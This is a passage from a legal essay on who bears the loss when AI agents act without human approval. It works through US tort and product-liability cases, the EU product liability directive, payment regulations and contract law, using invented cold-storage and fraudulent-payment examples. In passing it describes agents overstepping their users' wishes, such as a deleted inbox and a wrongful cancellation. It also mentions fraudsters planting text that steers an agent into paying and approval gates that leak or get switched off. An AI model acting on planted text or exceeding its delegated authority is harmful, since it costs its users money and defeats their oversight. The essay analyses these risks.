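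Heyneman lost only money, and US tort law often bars claims for purely financial loss. The design question is easier to isolate when property is damaged. Suppose the invented company also rents out cold storage, and its agent cancels a refrigeration maintenance contract that looks unused. The agent's developer provided no way to require approval for cancellations. Weeks later the cooling fails, ruining $200,000 of customers' goods, some belonging to restaurants and some to private wine collectors.

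### Whether an agent counts as a product

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The rule applies only to products, which traditionally meant physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law that courts may follow or ignore, extends the term to other things that people sell and use in a similar way. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) expects courts to adopt a similarly broad definition and treat agents as products. But he notes that a developer who runs the agent itself and charges for the output looks more like a service provider. Many companies rent out their agents this way, so this distinction could decide a case.

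The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida issued in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in the characters' messages.

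This distinction should help someone who complains about a missing control, because holding a cancellation for approval is a function of the harness and has little to do with what the model expresses. Still, the ruling came at an early stage of the case, concerned a chatbot with no power over anyone's accounts, and doesn't bind other courts. Garcia amended her complaint in July 2025, and the companies agreed to settle with her in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the app was defective.

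### The saw without an automatic stop

In 2005, Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor when his hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi table saw. The saw had no device to stop the blade when it touched skin, although the inventor of such a device, SawStop, had shown it to Ryobi in 2000. A jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011).

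Massachusetts juries balance a product's risks against its usefulness, and the opinion lists five factors for them to weigh. The same factors can be applied to the cold-storage agent:

| Factor | The saw | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | Severe hand injury | $200,000 of ruined goods |
| Likelihood | A hand can slip during a cut | Depends on how often the agent misjudges a contract |
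| Feasibility of a safer design | Disputed for a small saw | Competing products already have approval gates |
| Cost | "Less than $150" on a $179 saw | Some programming, plus reviewers' time |
| Drawbacks | A heavier saw, and false stops in wet wood | Delay, and refusals of valid actions |

The agent's developer seems to have a weaker feasibility argument than Ryobi had. No major power tool manufacturer had adopted SawStop, and the court held that this didn't defeat the claim, but most of the agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed could already pause an action for approval. The developer's cost argument also looks weaker, because SawStop could have raised the saw's price by more than 80%.

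SawStop works without anyone making a decision, as does a circuit breaker that halts payments. A confirmation step needs a person to notice the problem, so it is more like the saw's blade guard, which protects only people who use it. The saw case therefore supports a claim about a missing automatic limit better than one about a missing approval button.

Many US courts would also require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if such an alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Massachusetts is more lenient. Torruella cites an earlier case in which the jury found a snowmobile defective from the machine itself, without evidence of an alternative. Elsewhere, a working prototype that holds risky cancellations and lets the others through would help a claimant.

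Ryobi also objected that Osorio's argument condemned every cheap, portable saw. Courts usually reject claims that attack a whole category of product without offering a safer version. The objection failed because both sides had argued in detail about adding SawStop to this saw. An agent's developer could raise the same objection if a claimant insisted that a person approve every action, since the agent would then lose the autonomy its customers paid for. The opinion mentions a case in which another court let a manufacturer sell a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body but allowed more movement. Requiring approval for only a few dangerous actions would reduce an agent's autonomy much less than requiring it for all of them.

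### Cases that manufacturers won

Benjamin Fortune injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that also lacked flesh detection, and he lost before trial in *Fortune v. Techtronic Industries North America* (2015). The case fell under Utah's consumer expectations test, which asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary, prudent user would expect. Fortune had the guard in place, but the wood kicked back and broke it. Judge Stewart ruled that ordinary users know a spinning blade is dangerous, and he did not decide whether a safer design was practicable.

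The negligence claim also failed, because Utah courts don't recognise a duty to keep a non-defective product off the market when a safer one exists. FMG Law reported that Fortune's case went to appeal, so anyone relying on the decision should check its later history.

Stewart followed the court's opinion by Judge Hartz (2003) in an appeal about a riding lawnmower that had backed over a two-year-old boy. His mother argued that the manufacturer could have fitted a device to stop the mower from reversing with its blades running. Her claim failed because an ordinary user would have understood the danger of reversing that way.

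A developer could make the same argument about agents, since most people have heard that AI makes mistakes. The claimant's best answer is that an agent's powers, unlike a blade, are often not visible. A manager who connects an agent to the company's contracts may know that it misreads documents, but not that it can end a maintenance contract without asking. It is therefore harder for a claimant to win under this test the more plainly a product displays its dangerous powers.

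Utah also presumes that a product is not defective if it met the government standards of its time. Both sides in Fortune's case agreed that the saw met the applicable standards, so the presumption put him at a further disadvantage. The developer of an ordinary payment agent would have trouble relying on that presumption today, because most guidance on approval gates is voluntary.

A control that hinders legitimate work can also fail as an alternative design. New York Appellate Digest's *Absence of a Safety Device Which Would Reduce the Functionality* (2015) describes a New York appeal court's ruling that the lack of an interlock on a table saw was not a design defect, because an interlock would have made the saw less useful. An approval gate that stopped a company from paying wages while its approver was ill would be open to a similar criticism, but one with a substitute approver probably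 would not.

The choice of test can decide the case. *The post-Tincher landscape*, a note by the law firm Marshall Dennehey, describes a Pennsylvania case in which the court weighed risk against utility and refused to dismiss a claim over a saw that lacked flesh detection. The manufacturer had argued, as Ryobi did, that only larger and more expensive saws had the technology.

### Why a warning may not be enough

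Telling customers in a manual to check the agent's work doesn't seem enough to excuse a missing control. The Restatement's official commentary says that a warning doesn't replace a reasonably safe design. If the maker can reasonably remove a risk, it should do so instead of leaving a significant part of it and warning people. Herbosch infers that a developer may avoid liability by warning adequately about an unsafe agent, since the Restatement treats a missing warning as a separate kind of defect, but that seems too generous to developers.

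In the cold-storage case, a warning in the agent's manual would also have failed to reach the wine collectors, who never saw the manual and had no say in how the company used the agent.

Warnings help the developer more when software can't perform the necessary check. No harness can verify whether a supplier's finance director really phoned about a new bank account, so the developer may have to leave that check to the customer and explain why it matters. Herbosch points out that too many warnings make people less attentive, which is another reason to keep them for cases like this.

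### Hand's test for the developer and the deployer

Negligence concerns what the developer or deployer did, so a claimant can use it even if the court decides that the agent isn't a product. Judge Learned Hand gave the usual economic test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Reviewers miss some errors, so for a confirmation step the right-hand side becomes P × d × L, with d as the catch rate from the earlier break-even calculation. A court would count losses to outsiders, such as the wine collectors, as part of L.

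Suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, whose agents cancel 50,000 contracts a year. Ten of these cancellations wrongly end a service that protects goods or people, and each of the ten causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $2 million. A confirmation step costs $150,000 a year to build and maintain, and each review costs the customer $3. If the harness requires confirmation for every cancellation, the burden is $300,000 a year. If it requires confirmation for only the 2,000 that affect refrigeration, alarms and similar services, and these include all ten errors, the burden is $156,000.

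| Errors that reviewers catch | Loss prevented per year | Ask about all 50,000 ($300,000) | Ask about 2,000 ($156,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | Not due | Not due |
| 13.6% | $272,000 | Not due | Due |
| 45% | $900,000 | Due | Due |

The catch rates come from the experiments on coding agents and office tasks described earlier, and the other figures are invented. They suggest that a developer may have no duty to ask for confirmation of every action but still be negligent for not asking about the few that matter. Selective confirmation should also do better than the table assumes, because it causes less approval fatigue.

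A developer can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular cancellation. As Herbosch explains, negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and the wrongful cancellation of an important service clearly is. California's AB 316, which is in force, also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself, though they can still argue that someone else was at fault.

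Herbosch describes the developer's main duties as making reliable software and explaining how to use it safely, while the deployer must choose a suitable agent and supervise it carefully. How much care the deployer owes depends on its relationship with the victim. For example, a storage company normally owes its customers reasonable care for their goods, whether a person or an AI agent handles its contracts.

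Once the developer has built the feature, the deployer's burden is small. An average customer in the example has two risky cancellations a year, and reviewing them costs $6. Wrong cancellations cost that customer an expected $2,000 a year, and reviewers would prevent $272 of that even at the 13.6% rate. A company that switched the feature off to avoid two prompts a year would have difficulty defending that decision as reasonable.

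In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology Digest), Htin doubts that courts can use the existing formula for human oversight. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, the burden of having a doctor verify each result is practically infinite. This objection is serious for medical scans but weak for payments and contracts, where the reviewer can usually phone someone who knows the answer.

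### What changes under the EU's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. In the US, whether software is a product remains an open question. The directive has been in force since December 2024 but covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an older agent under the new ones.

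Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Several of the listed factors bear on a missing control:

- **Design and instructions.** The court looks at the product's technical features and at how the maker presents it.
- **Foreseeable use.** The directive's recitals include misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and give the example of a machine user who loses concentration. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless requests seems comparable.
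- **Effects of other products.** A court can consider what happens when the agent connects to a bank or a contract system.
- **Safety requirements.** These include cybersecurity rules that affect safety.
- **Later control.** If the developer keeps control of the agent after release, for example by sending updates, the court can judge its safety as of the moment that control ends.

A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so the claimant can't win only by pointing to a rival with an approval gate. But under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to the Restatement's position.

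The directive also helps claimants with proof. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. For an agent, that might include its logs, earlier incident reports and the developer's own tests of the approval screen. Article 10 then adds presumptions, which the defendant may rebut:

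| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | Causation |
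| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and defect or causation is likely | Defect, causation or both |

For the last presumption to apply, Article 10 requires the claimant to show both difficulty and a likely defect or causal link. Htin describes it as if difficulty alone were enough.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property they use only for professional purposes. The wine collectors could therefore sue the developer for their ruined bottles, but the restaurants that stored food in the same room would have to rely on ordinary national law.

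Claimants sue under national law, which member states must bring into line with the directive by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as they can. A company selling agents across the EU should therefore check the statute and its start date in each country.

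### Whether the reviewer would have caught the error

In most US courts, a claimant must show that the missing control would more likely than not have prevented the harm. This can be hard to prove when the control is a human reviewer. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, there is an 86.4% chance that a reviewer would have approved the one that caused the harm. According to the earlier table, a developer is careless if it omits the selective gate at that catch rate. Yet each victim could lose on causation, because the gate would probably not have prevented that victim's harm.

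The average needn't decide the case, though. The company's facilities manager may have known that the refrigeration contract was essential and, if so, would have rejected the cancellation immediately, just as Heyneman would have balked at the sponsorship. So the claimant should establish who would have received the request, what that person knew, and what the screen would have shown.

Some US states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival, even if they would probably have died anyway. Herbosch compares the causation problem in AI cases to the one in medical malpractice and argues that courts could extend the solutions they found there. Under that approach, a victim who lost a 13.6% chance of avoiding $200,000 of damage might recover $27,200. But courts developed the rule mainly for doctors and patients, and a claimant would have to persuade them to apply it to software.

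Claims about automatic controls avoid most of this difficulty. A harness rule that blocked every cancellation of a refrigeration contract would have blocked this one. So the claimant may do better to propose a rule, with human approval only for exceptions. EU claimants have an easier start in either case, because a court may presume causation. The defendant could try to rebut that presumption with evidence that reviewers approve nearly everything, but may not want to if it sells an approval feature, because the same evidence would show that the feature doesn't work.

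### When someone switches the control off

A developer has a strong defence if someone else disabled a working control. In *Braswell v. Cincinnati Incorporated* (Justia, 2013), a worker had an accident while reaching into a metal press to remove a jammed piece. Someone had already removed or disabled the press's safety equipment. The manufacturer won, partly because a later owner had modified the machine and created the danger.

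A user's own mistake doesn't always protect the manufacturer. Osorio wasn't using the blade guard, and the jury found him 35% at fault. That would have cut his award to $975,000 if it had rested on negligence alone, but he received the full $1.5 million because the jury also found a breach of warranty. In *Anderson v. Techtronic Industries North America, Inc.* (Justia), a federal case from Florida, the manufacturer also blamed a user who had removed the guard. The jury rejected the user's negligence claim but found for him on strict product liability.

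In both cases, the complaint was that the saw lacked an automatic stop, which could have worked even with the guard removed. A payment agent needs a similar backup. If it has a hard spending cap as well as an approval prompt, the company still has some protection when the prompt is turned off. A developer would be easier to criticise if the same switch turned off both controls.

It also matters how the control was turned off. A harness that someone has rewritten resembles the altered press, but a "don't ask again" button is part of the developer's design. Developers can hardly call its use unforeseeable, given how many Claude Code users have turned off prompts.

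Yao sensibly proposes that a user should bear more of the blame after making an informed choice to relax a specific control, if that choice is proportionate to the risk. But a general choice of "autonomous mode" shouldn't cover every legally important act. In Yao's example, permission to send replies doesn't include permission to invent defamatory claims about someone. Similarly, permission to tidy up old subscriptions shouldn't extend to the refrigeration contract. The storage customers didn't agree to any of this, so the company's choice shouldn't reduce what they can recover, though it may affect how the company and the developer divide the damages.

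### A control that exists but leaks

An agent built on one of the frameworks that Khan tested may have a stop button that does not work. The claimant can then easily describe an alternative design, because it is the control that the product is already supposed to have. Khan's gate suggests that a repair is practicable and adds little delay.

The consumer expectations test may also favour the claimant more when a control only partly works than when it is missing. Users can see that a product has no stop button, and may take more care. Few would expect an action to go through after the screen says "cancelled". Fortune's lawyers made a similar argument about the broken guard, that nobody using a guard expects to touch the blade, and lost. But the saw came with warnings about kickback, which Fortune had read and understood. Users have less reason to be careful when nothing in a framework indicates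 that its pause is partial.

A leak doesn't make every product defective. It may occur only after an unusual combination of actions, and the cost of the repair still matters under Hand's test. The developer must also have made the product that leaked. Under the EU directive, a volunteer who publishes open-source software outside any commercial activity isn't liable, but a company that builds the same code into a commercial agent can be. That company would be wise to run the pause tests described earlier before selling the agent.

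### The person who clicked

Adding a confirmation step can make the person who confirms a defendant. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge" because the driver absorbed blame for a system in which her job was to watch passively for a rare failure.

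*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that companies can deliberately use reviewers in this way. Developers have long blamed accidents on human error, and a reviewer gives them one more person to blame. Contracts can shift more of the risk, for example by making the customer responsible for supervising the agent. The EU directive blocks part of this strategy, since manufacturers can't contract out of their liability under it to injured people. In the US, the result depends on the state and the contract.

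Suppose the storage company's agent did have a confirmation step. The screen read "Cancel vendor 1182?", and a clerk who had approved dozens of similar requests that morning clicked yes. The four writers would handle this case differently.

Herbosch would use existing tort law with modest changes. A more informative screen can count as a reasonable alternative design, so the developer may be liable for showing a vendor number when it could have shown what the contract did. The more the storage company knew about the agent's limits, the larger its share of the responsibility would be. He would also slightly relax the standard of care for people who supervise routine, repetitive work, because people can't stay alert indefinitely.

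Yao would first check the log. Before a high-risk action, the agent should have described what it was about to do and obtained the user's agreement, and "Cancel vendor 1182?" gives very little detail. If the developer controlled the records and kept poor ones, Yao would count that as evidence of a defect and might shift the burden of proof. The proposal is practical because a court can check whether a confirmation gate existed and what it displayed. Yao's comparison of the agent to an independent contractor who chose the wrong method is less convincing. The victim can sue a contractor but not an agent, so holding the developer liable needs its own justification.

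Htin would place separate duties on the two companies. The storage company would be negligent if it put the clerk in that role without designing the work around human attention and training her for failures. The developer would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Developers would know what to do, but a company could follow a standard on paper and still sell a confirmation screen on which people approve almost everything.

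Tschider goes furthest, because she doubts that current negligence or product liability law can fix the problem. She wants legislation that moves responsibility from the people in the loop to those outside it, who design, test and manage the system. That would protect the clerk better than the other proposals, but lawmakers would have to act.

Under current US law, Herbosch's approach is the easiest for a court to adopt because it needs no new statute or new burden of proof. Yao's questions about the log would still help a judge apply it. The judge could ask whether the clerk had the information, time and authority to refuse, and blame her less for each one she lacked. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get used to confirmation gates.

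The share of planted bad requests that reviewers stop would be valuable evidence for either side. A developer could defend its screen by showing that reviewers caught most of them in tests. But if reviewers caught only 5% and the developer sold the screen unchanged, its own records would show that it knew the safeguard didn't work. Some companies might be tempted not to measure, but a claimant could then use Hand's test against them, because sending a few fake requests is very little burden.

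## Who bears a purely financial loss when nobody confirmed

The wine collectors in the cold-storage example could sue over ruined bottles, but a company whose agent pays $48,000 to a fraudster suffers pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't follow from injury to a person or damage to other property. Product liability law mostly excludes such losses. Payment law and contract law instead determine who bears them, usually the company that gave the agent its credentials. An approval button inside that company does little to change this, but it matters more if the bank or the supplier has agreed to wait for the approval.

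### The economic loss rule in US tort law

In the leading case, *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the turbine maker for more than $8 million in repair costs and lost income after the ships' turbines failed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty, in negligence or strict liability, to prevent a product from damaging itself.

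The court reasoned mostly that businesses can protect themselves by contract. They can bargain for a warranty, accept a weaker one for a lower price, and insure against lost profits. Tort law has no limit on liability comparable to a contract's. If the charterers could recover their lost income, the businesses that hired ships from them might claim too, and then those businesses' customers.

East River concerned a product that damaged only itself, so the ruling doesn't exactly fit an agent that mistakenly sends away its user's money. The court also left open whether anyone can ever sue in tort under maritime law for economic loss alone, and its decision doesn't bind state courts that apply their own tort law. Still, the court's reasoning fits a company that chose an agent, accepted its terms and then lost money. Geistfeld writes in *The Contractually Based Economic Loss Rule in Tort Law*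 that a growing majority of courts follow East River when a product damages only itself, though he considers the decision an error that endangers consumers.

The main exception is damage to other property, which is why the cold-storage claim can go ahead. The company might argue that its $48,000 was also "other property". That argument is weak, because a bank balance is a debt the bank owes its customer, and if it counted as property, almost any financial loss would be property damage. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about the turbines' component parts, because accepting it would have meant that nearly every machine that breaks down had damaged "property".

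Other exceptions vary by state. Many states allow claims for fraud or negligent misrepresentation, and the court noted that California had recognised a claim for negligently disrupting someone's expected business. Some courts had also let users sue when a defect put them in danger, even if it damaged only the product itself. The justices found that approach too unpredictable, and it wouldn't cover a payment to a fraudster, which puts nobody in physical danger.

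### Lost money and lost data under the EU directive

Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It covers lost money only when the loss results from one of those. A recital, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, adds that pure economic loss shouldn't trigger liability by itself. The company couldn't claim in any case, because only individuals can.

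The law protects people better against the loss of data than against a purely financial loss. If a commercially sold agent deleted someone's family photos, as OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them and, where national law allows, compensation for distress. If a backup restored the photos for free, there would normally be no financial loss to claim.

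The directive excludes data that someone uses for work, even if they also use it privately, but it covers property used for both. If a defective agent wrecked a freelancer's laptop, she could claim for the laptop but not for a lost inbox that held both family and client messages.

Under the directive, a developer may have to compensate a person whose agent deleted their holiday photos but owe nothing to a person whose agent emptied their savings account. The second person has to rely on other law, which the directive does not affect.

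### Whether a US bank must refund the payment

US law has separate rules in force for consumers' accounts, credit cards and business transfers. Under each, a customer who gives an agent a credential may count as having authorised payments they never wanted.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what a consumer can owe for a transfer they didn't authorise. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* removes that protection if the consumer gave their card or login to the person who made the transfer. The consumer is then fully liable, even if that person exceeded their authority. The protection returns only after the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers, so someone who stops an agent in its own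 app should also call the bank.

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. This probably doesn't help the consumer. Either the agent's provider is the person who received the login, or the consumer made the transfer using a tool, and the bank can call both authorised. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin considers this kind of dispute between a user and a bank "largely settled". That seems right for an agent that merely misjudges a purchase, although Goodwin cites no court decision about software.

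Who bears the loss is less clear when a fraudster hijacks the agent. If the fraudster steals the login from the agent and uses it directly, the transfer is unauthorised, because the CFPB's commentary covers credentials obtained through fraud. If the fraudster instead plants text that causes the agent to pay, the consumer can argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer, but the bank will answer that the consumer's own agent did.

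Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. A user has apparent authority when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the user may act. As under Regulation E, a cardholder who lends the card to someone who overspends is liable until the cardholder tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's transactions. The limit also protects businesses, though a company with 10 or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up.

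Consumers may also be able to avoid the loss by disputing a credit card charge. According to Goodwin, they can do this if they didn't accept the purchase or it didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin expects some consumers to dispute charges simply because they dislike what the agent chose.

Business payment orders and wire transfers fall under Article 4-A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that also governs cancellation. The Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* sets out two ways an order can bind a company. First, the company may have authorised the order or be responsible for it under the law of agency. Second, if the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the order generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. An AI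 agent that holds the company's real credential will normally pass the procedure.

An exception protects customers who can prove that the order came from a true outsider. The Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* reproduces New York's version, in effect since 3 June 2026. The exception fails if the person behind the order got into the customer's payment systems, or obtained the means to beat the security procedure from a source the customer controlled, whether or not the customer was careless. If a fraudster stole a bank key from the customer's agent, the customer would therefore bear the loss.

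Article 4-A also lets the company require the bank to enforce confirmation. The bank must follow the agreed security procedure and, in general, the customer's written limits on which payment orders it may accept. The company could instruct the bank not to pay a new account until a second employee approves the payment in the bank's own system. If the bank then paid the $48,000 without that approval, it would probably have to refund the money. The bank has no such duty if the approval step exists only in the company's harness.

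### Consent in the UK and the EU

The test in UK law is whether the payer consented in the form agreed with their payment provider. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* explains that payers usually consent by authenticating the payment, for example with a PIN or a fingerprint. They have still consented if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket, or if they tapped "approve" without reading.

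If nobody authenticated the payment, a payer in the UK is in a stronger position than one in the US. The provider has to prove that it applied authentication properly, and must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer. If the provider didn't apply strong customer authentication where the law required it, it generally has to refund the payment. The UK rules are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which uses the same tests of consent and authentication.

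This protection has gaps when an agent makes the payment. Decisions by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service suggest that giving someone unrestricted use of a card and PIN can make their payments authorised, and giving an agent standing access to an account looks similar. Companies may also have less protection than consumers, because UK and EU law let larger businesses agree to different terms with their payment providers.

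The UK also has a scheme to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into approving a bank transfer, but it fits badly when the fraudster tricks an agent. The payment may count as authorised, even though the person never made the kind of judgement that the scheme examines. Coyle warns that payment law, consumer protection and product liability could all fail to cover such losses.

The UK government hasn't changed the rules for agent payments, but it is considering it. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, reports that the government used a July 2026 consultation to ask whether the law on consent, authentication and liability should change for these payments. The hardest cases are those where the agent stays within its formal permissions but does something its user wouldn't have expected. Ashfords gives the example of an invoice that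 matches a purchase order although the buyer disputes the goods.

### What the card networks added in 2026

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for agent payments. Goodwin says both networks want to slow adoption, make users define accurately what an agent may do, and keep the transactions secure. Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with it, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction.

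These rules bind businesses in the card system and don't give customers an automatic refund. A provider that follows them can probably avoid network fines, but customers can still sue it for exceeding the authority they gave it. The records may help them. If a customer set a $500 limit and the log shows a $900 purchase, the provider will have trouble arguing that it enforced the limit.

### How software can sign a contract for its user

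A company usually can't get out of a contract by pointing out that no human read it. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 US states have enacted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An "electronic agent" is any program that someone uses to act without human review, so the term covers a simple reordering script as well as an AI agent.

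According to the Act's official comment, when a machine makes a contract, the intention comes from the person who programs and uses the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comment, this includes acts by the person's software, such as a computer issuing a purchase order when stock runs low.

The company also cannot treat the agent as an employee who exceeded their authority. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer.

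### Undoing an order made by mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of some errors, but it is narrower than several commentators suggest. It covers only errors the individual made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, and only if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct them. The individual must promptly report the error and return or destroy what they received, as the other side reasonably instructs. They must also not have benefited from what they received, a condition that appears in the Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error*. A contract can't remove this right.

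Suppose a shopper types 100 instead of 1 when ordering mugs from a seller's automated system, and the system ships them without asking the shopper to confirm the order. Section 10 can help the shopper. If the system had shown the order and asked for confirmation, the shopper would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Now suppose the shopper's own agent orders 100 mugs by itself. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, discuss a similar error and suggest that customers can reverse such transactions if the agent gave them no way to correct the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the provision similarly. But the official comment says the provision covers only errors by individuals, and that other rules govern errors by an electronic agent. A court could interpret the provision more broadly, but shoppers can't rely on that.

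Another part of section 10 is more useful to businesses. Two parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a phone call to confirm large orders. If only one party follows it, and the procedure would have caught an error, that party can avoid the error's effect. This rule covers mistakes by machines as well as people.

Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a serious effect, and the mistaken party must not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (extremely unfair). They imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would have reason to know of the mistake only if the booking mentioned Texas. A court might also decide that people who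 use agents accept the risk of such errors.

Article 11 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, in force since 2000, requires online sellers to give customers a way to find and correct input errors before they order. Businesses contracting with each other can agree to waive this requirement, and it doesn't cover contracts made entirely by email. The directive leaves the consequences of a breach largely to national law.

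Under Article 8 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer isn't bound by an online order if the button that places it isn't clearly labelled as creating a duty to pay, for example with the words "order with obligation to pay". The rule is designed for a consumer who sees the button, and it is unclear how it applies when an agent clicks a correctly labelled one. EU consumers often have a simpler remedy, because they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Exceptions include fixed-date hotel bookings and event tickets.

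None of these consumer rights helps a company that regrets a renewal.

### Claims against the agent's provider

A user who can't recover the money from the bank or the supplier may seek it from the company that provided the agent. The payment statutes don't settle this dispute. Goodwin expects courts to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

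The written contract often determines in advance who bears the loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes standard terms under which suppliers provide software "as is", exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid. The law firm's examples include an agent that wrongly authorises a supplier payment, and the firm notes that the customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly.

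If the invented company pays $500 a month for its agent and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most $6,000 of its $48,000 loss. It first has to show that the provider broke the contract, which is difficult if the provider promised very little.

Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause binds only the provider and its customer, so it can't stop an outsider who loses money from suing the provider, and it gives the customer no defence against its own bank or supplier. US courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, but they seldom do so for a business that could have chosen another product.

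A negligence claim might not depend on the contract's promises, but in many US states the economic loss rule applies to it too. English courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant from it. A provider that agrees to act as the customer's legal agent would be easier to sue, because it would owe duties of loyalty and care. Providers therefore have a reason to deny that role in their terms.

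Consumers have somewhat more protection. US regulators can pursue a provider for unfair or deceptive practices, for instance if it advertised a confirmation step that didn't work. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act offers repeat performance or a price reduction, but Coyle considers these remedies often inadequate for expensive or irreversible transactions. For example, someone whose agent sent their savings to a stranger might recover only one month's subscription fee.

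The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US bill that two senators announced on 1 October 2026, wouldn't fill this gap. The bill, which is still a proposal, would create civil and criminal liability when agents hack into systems, and an agent that pays a false invoice with its own company's credential hasn't hacked into one.

### Who pays for the $48,000 payment

Suppose the US company's agent sends the $48,000 to the fraudster by wire, and nobody confirms the payment. The company has several places to look for the money:

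| Possible source | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company's bank | No refund, because the order passed the agreed security procedure |
| The fraudster | A strong claim against someone the company may never find |
| The agent's provider | At most $6,000, and only if it broke the contract |
| A product liability claim | Probably nothing, because the company lost only money |

The real supplier still hasn't been paid. Paying the wrong person doesn't normally cancel a debt, so the company may have to pay the $48,000 again. It has a better argument against paying twice if the fraudster sent the new payment details from the supplier's hacked email account. In such cases, some US courts have considered which side was better placed to prevent the fraud, but a company that never called the supplier to check would still look careless.

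In the UK or the EU, the company should first check whether its bank had to apply strong customer authentication and whether it did. An exemption for corporate payments, or a contract that excludes the usual refund rules, could leave the company in the same position as the US company.

### Who pays for the renewal

If the agent signs the 12-month renewal without approval, the company probably owes the supplier the contract price, $30,000 in the earlier example. Section 14 allows a contract to form without human review, and section 10's protection for individuals doesn't apply because the error was the agent's. The law of mistake is unlikely to help the company unless the supplier had reason to know something was wrong.

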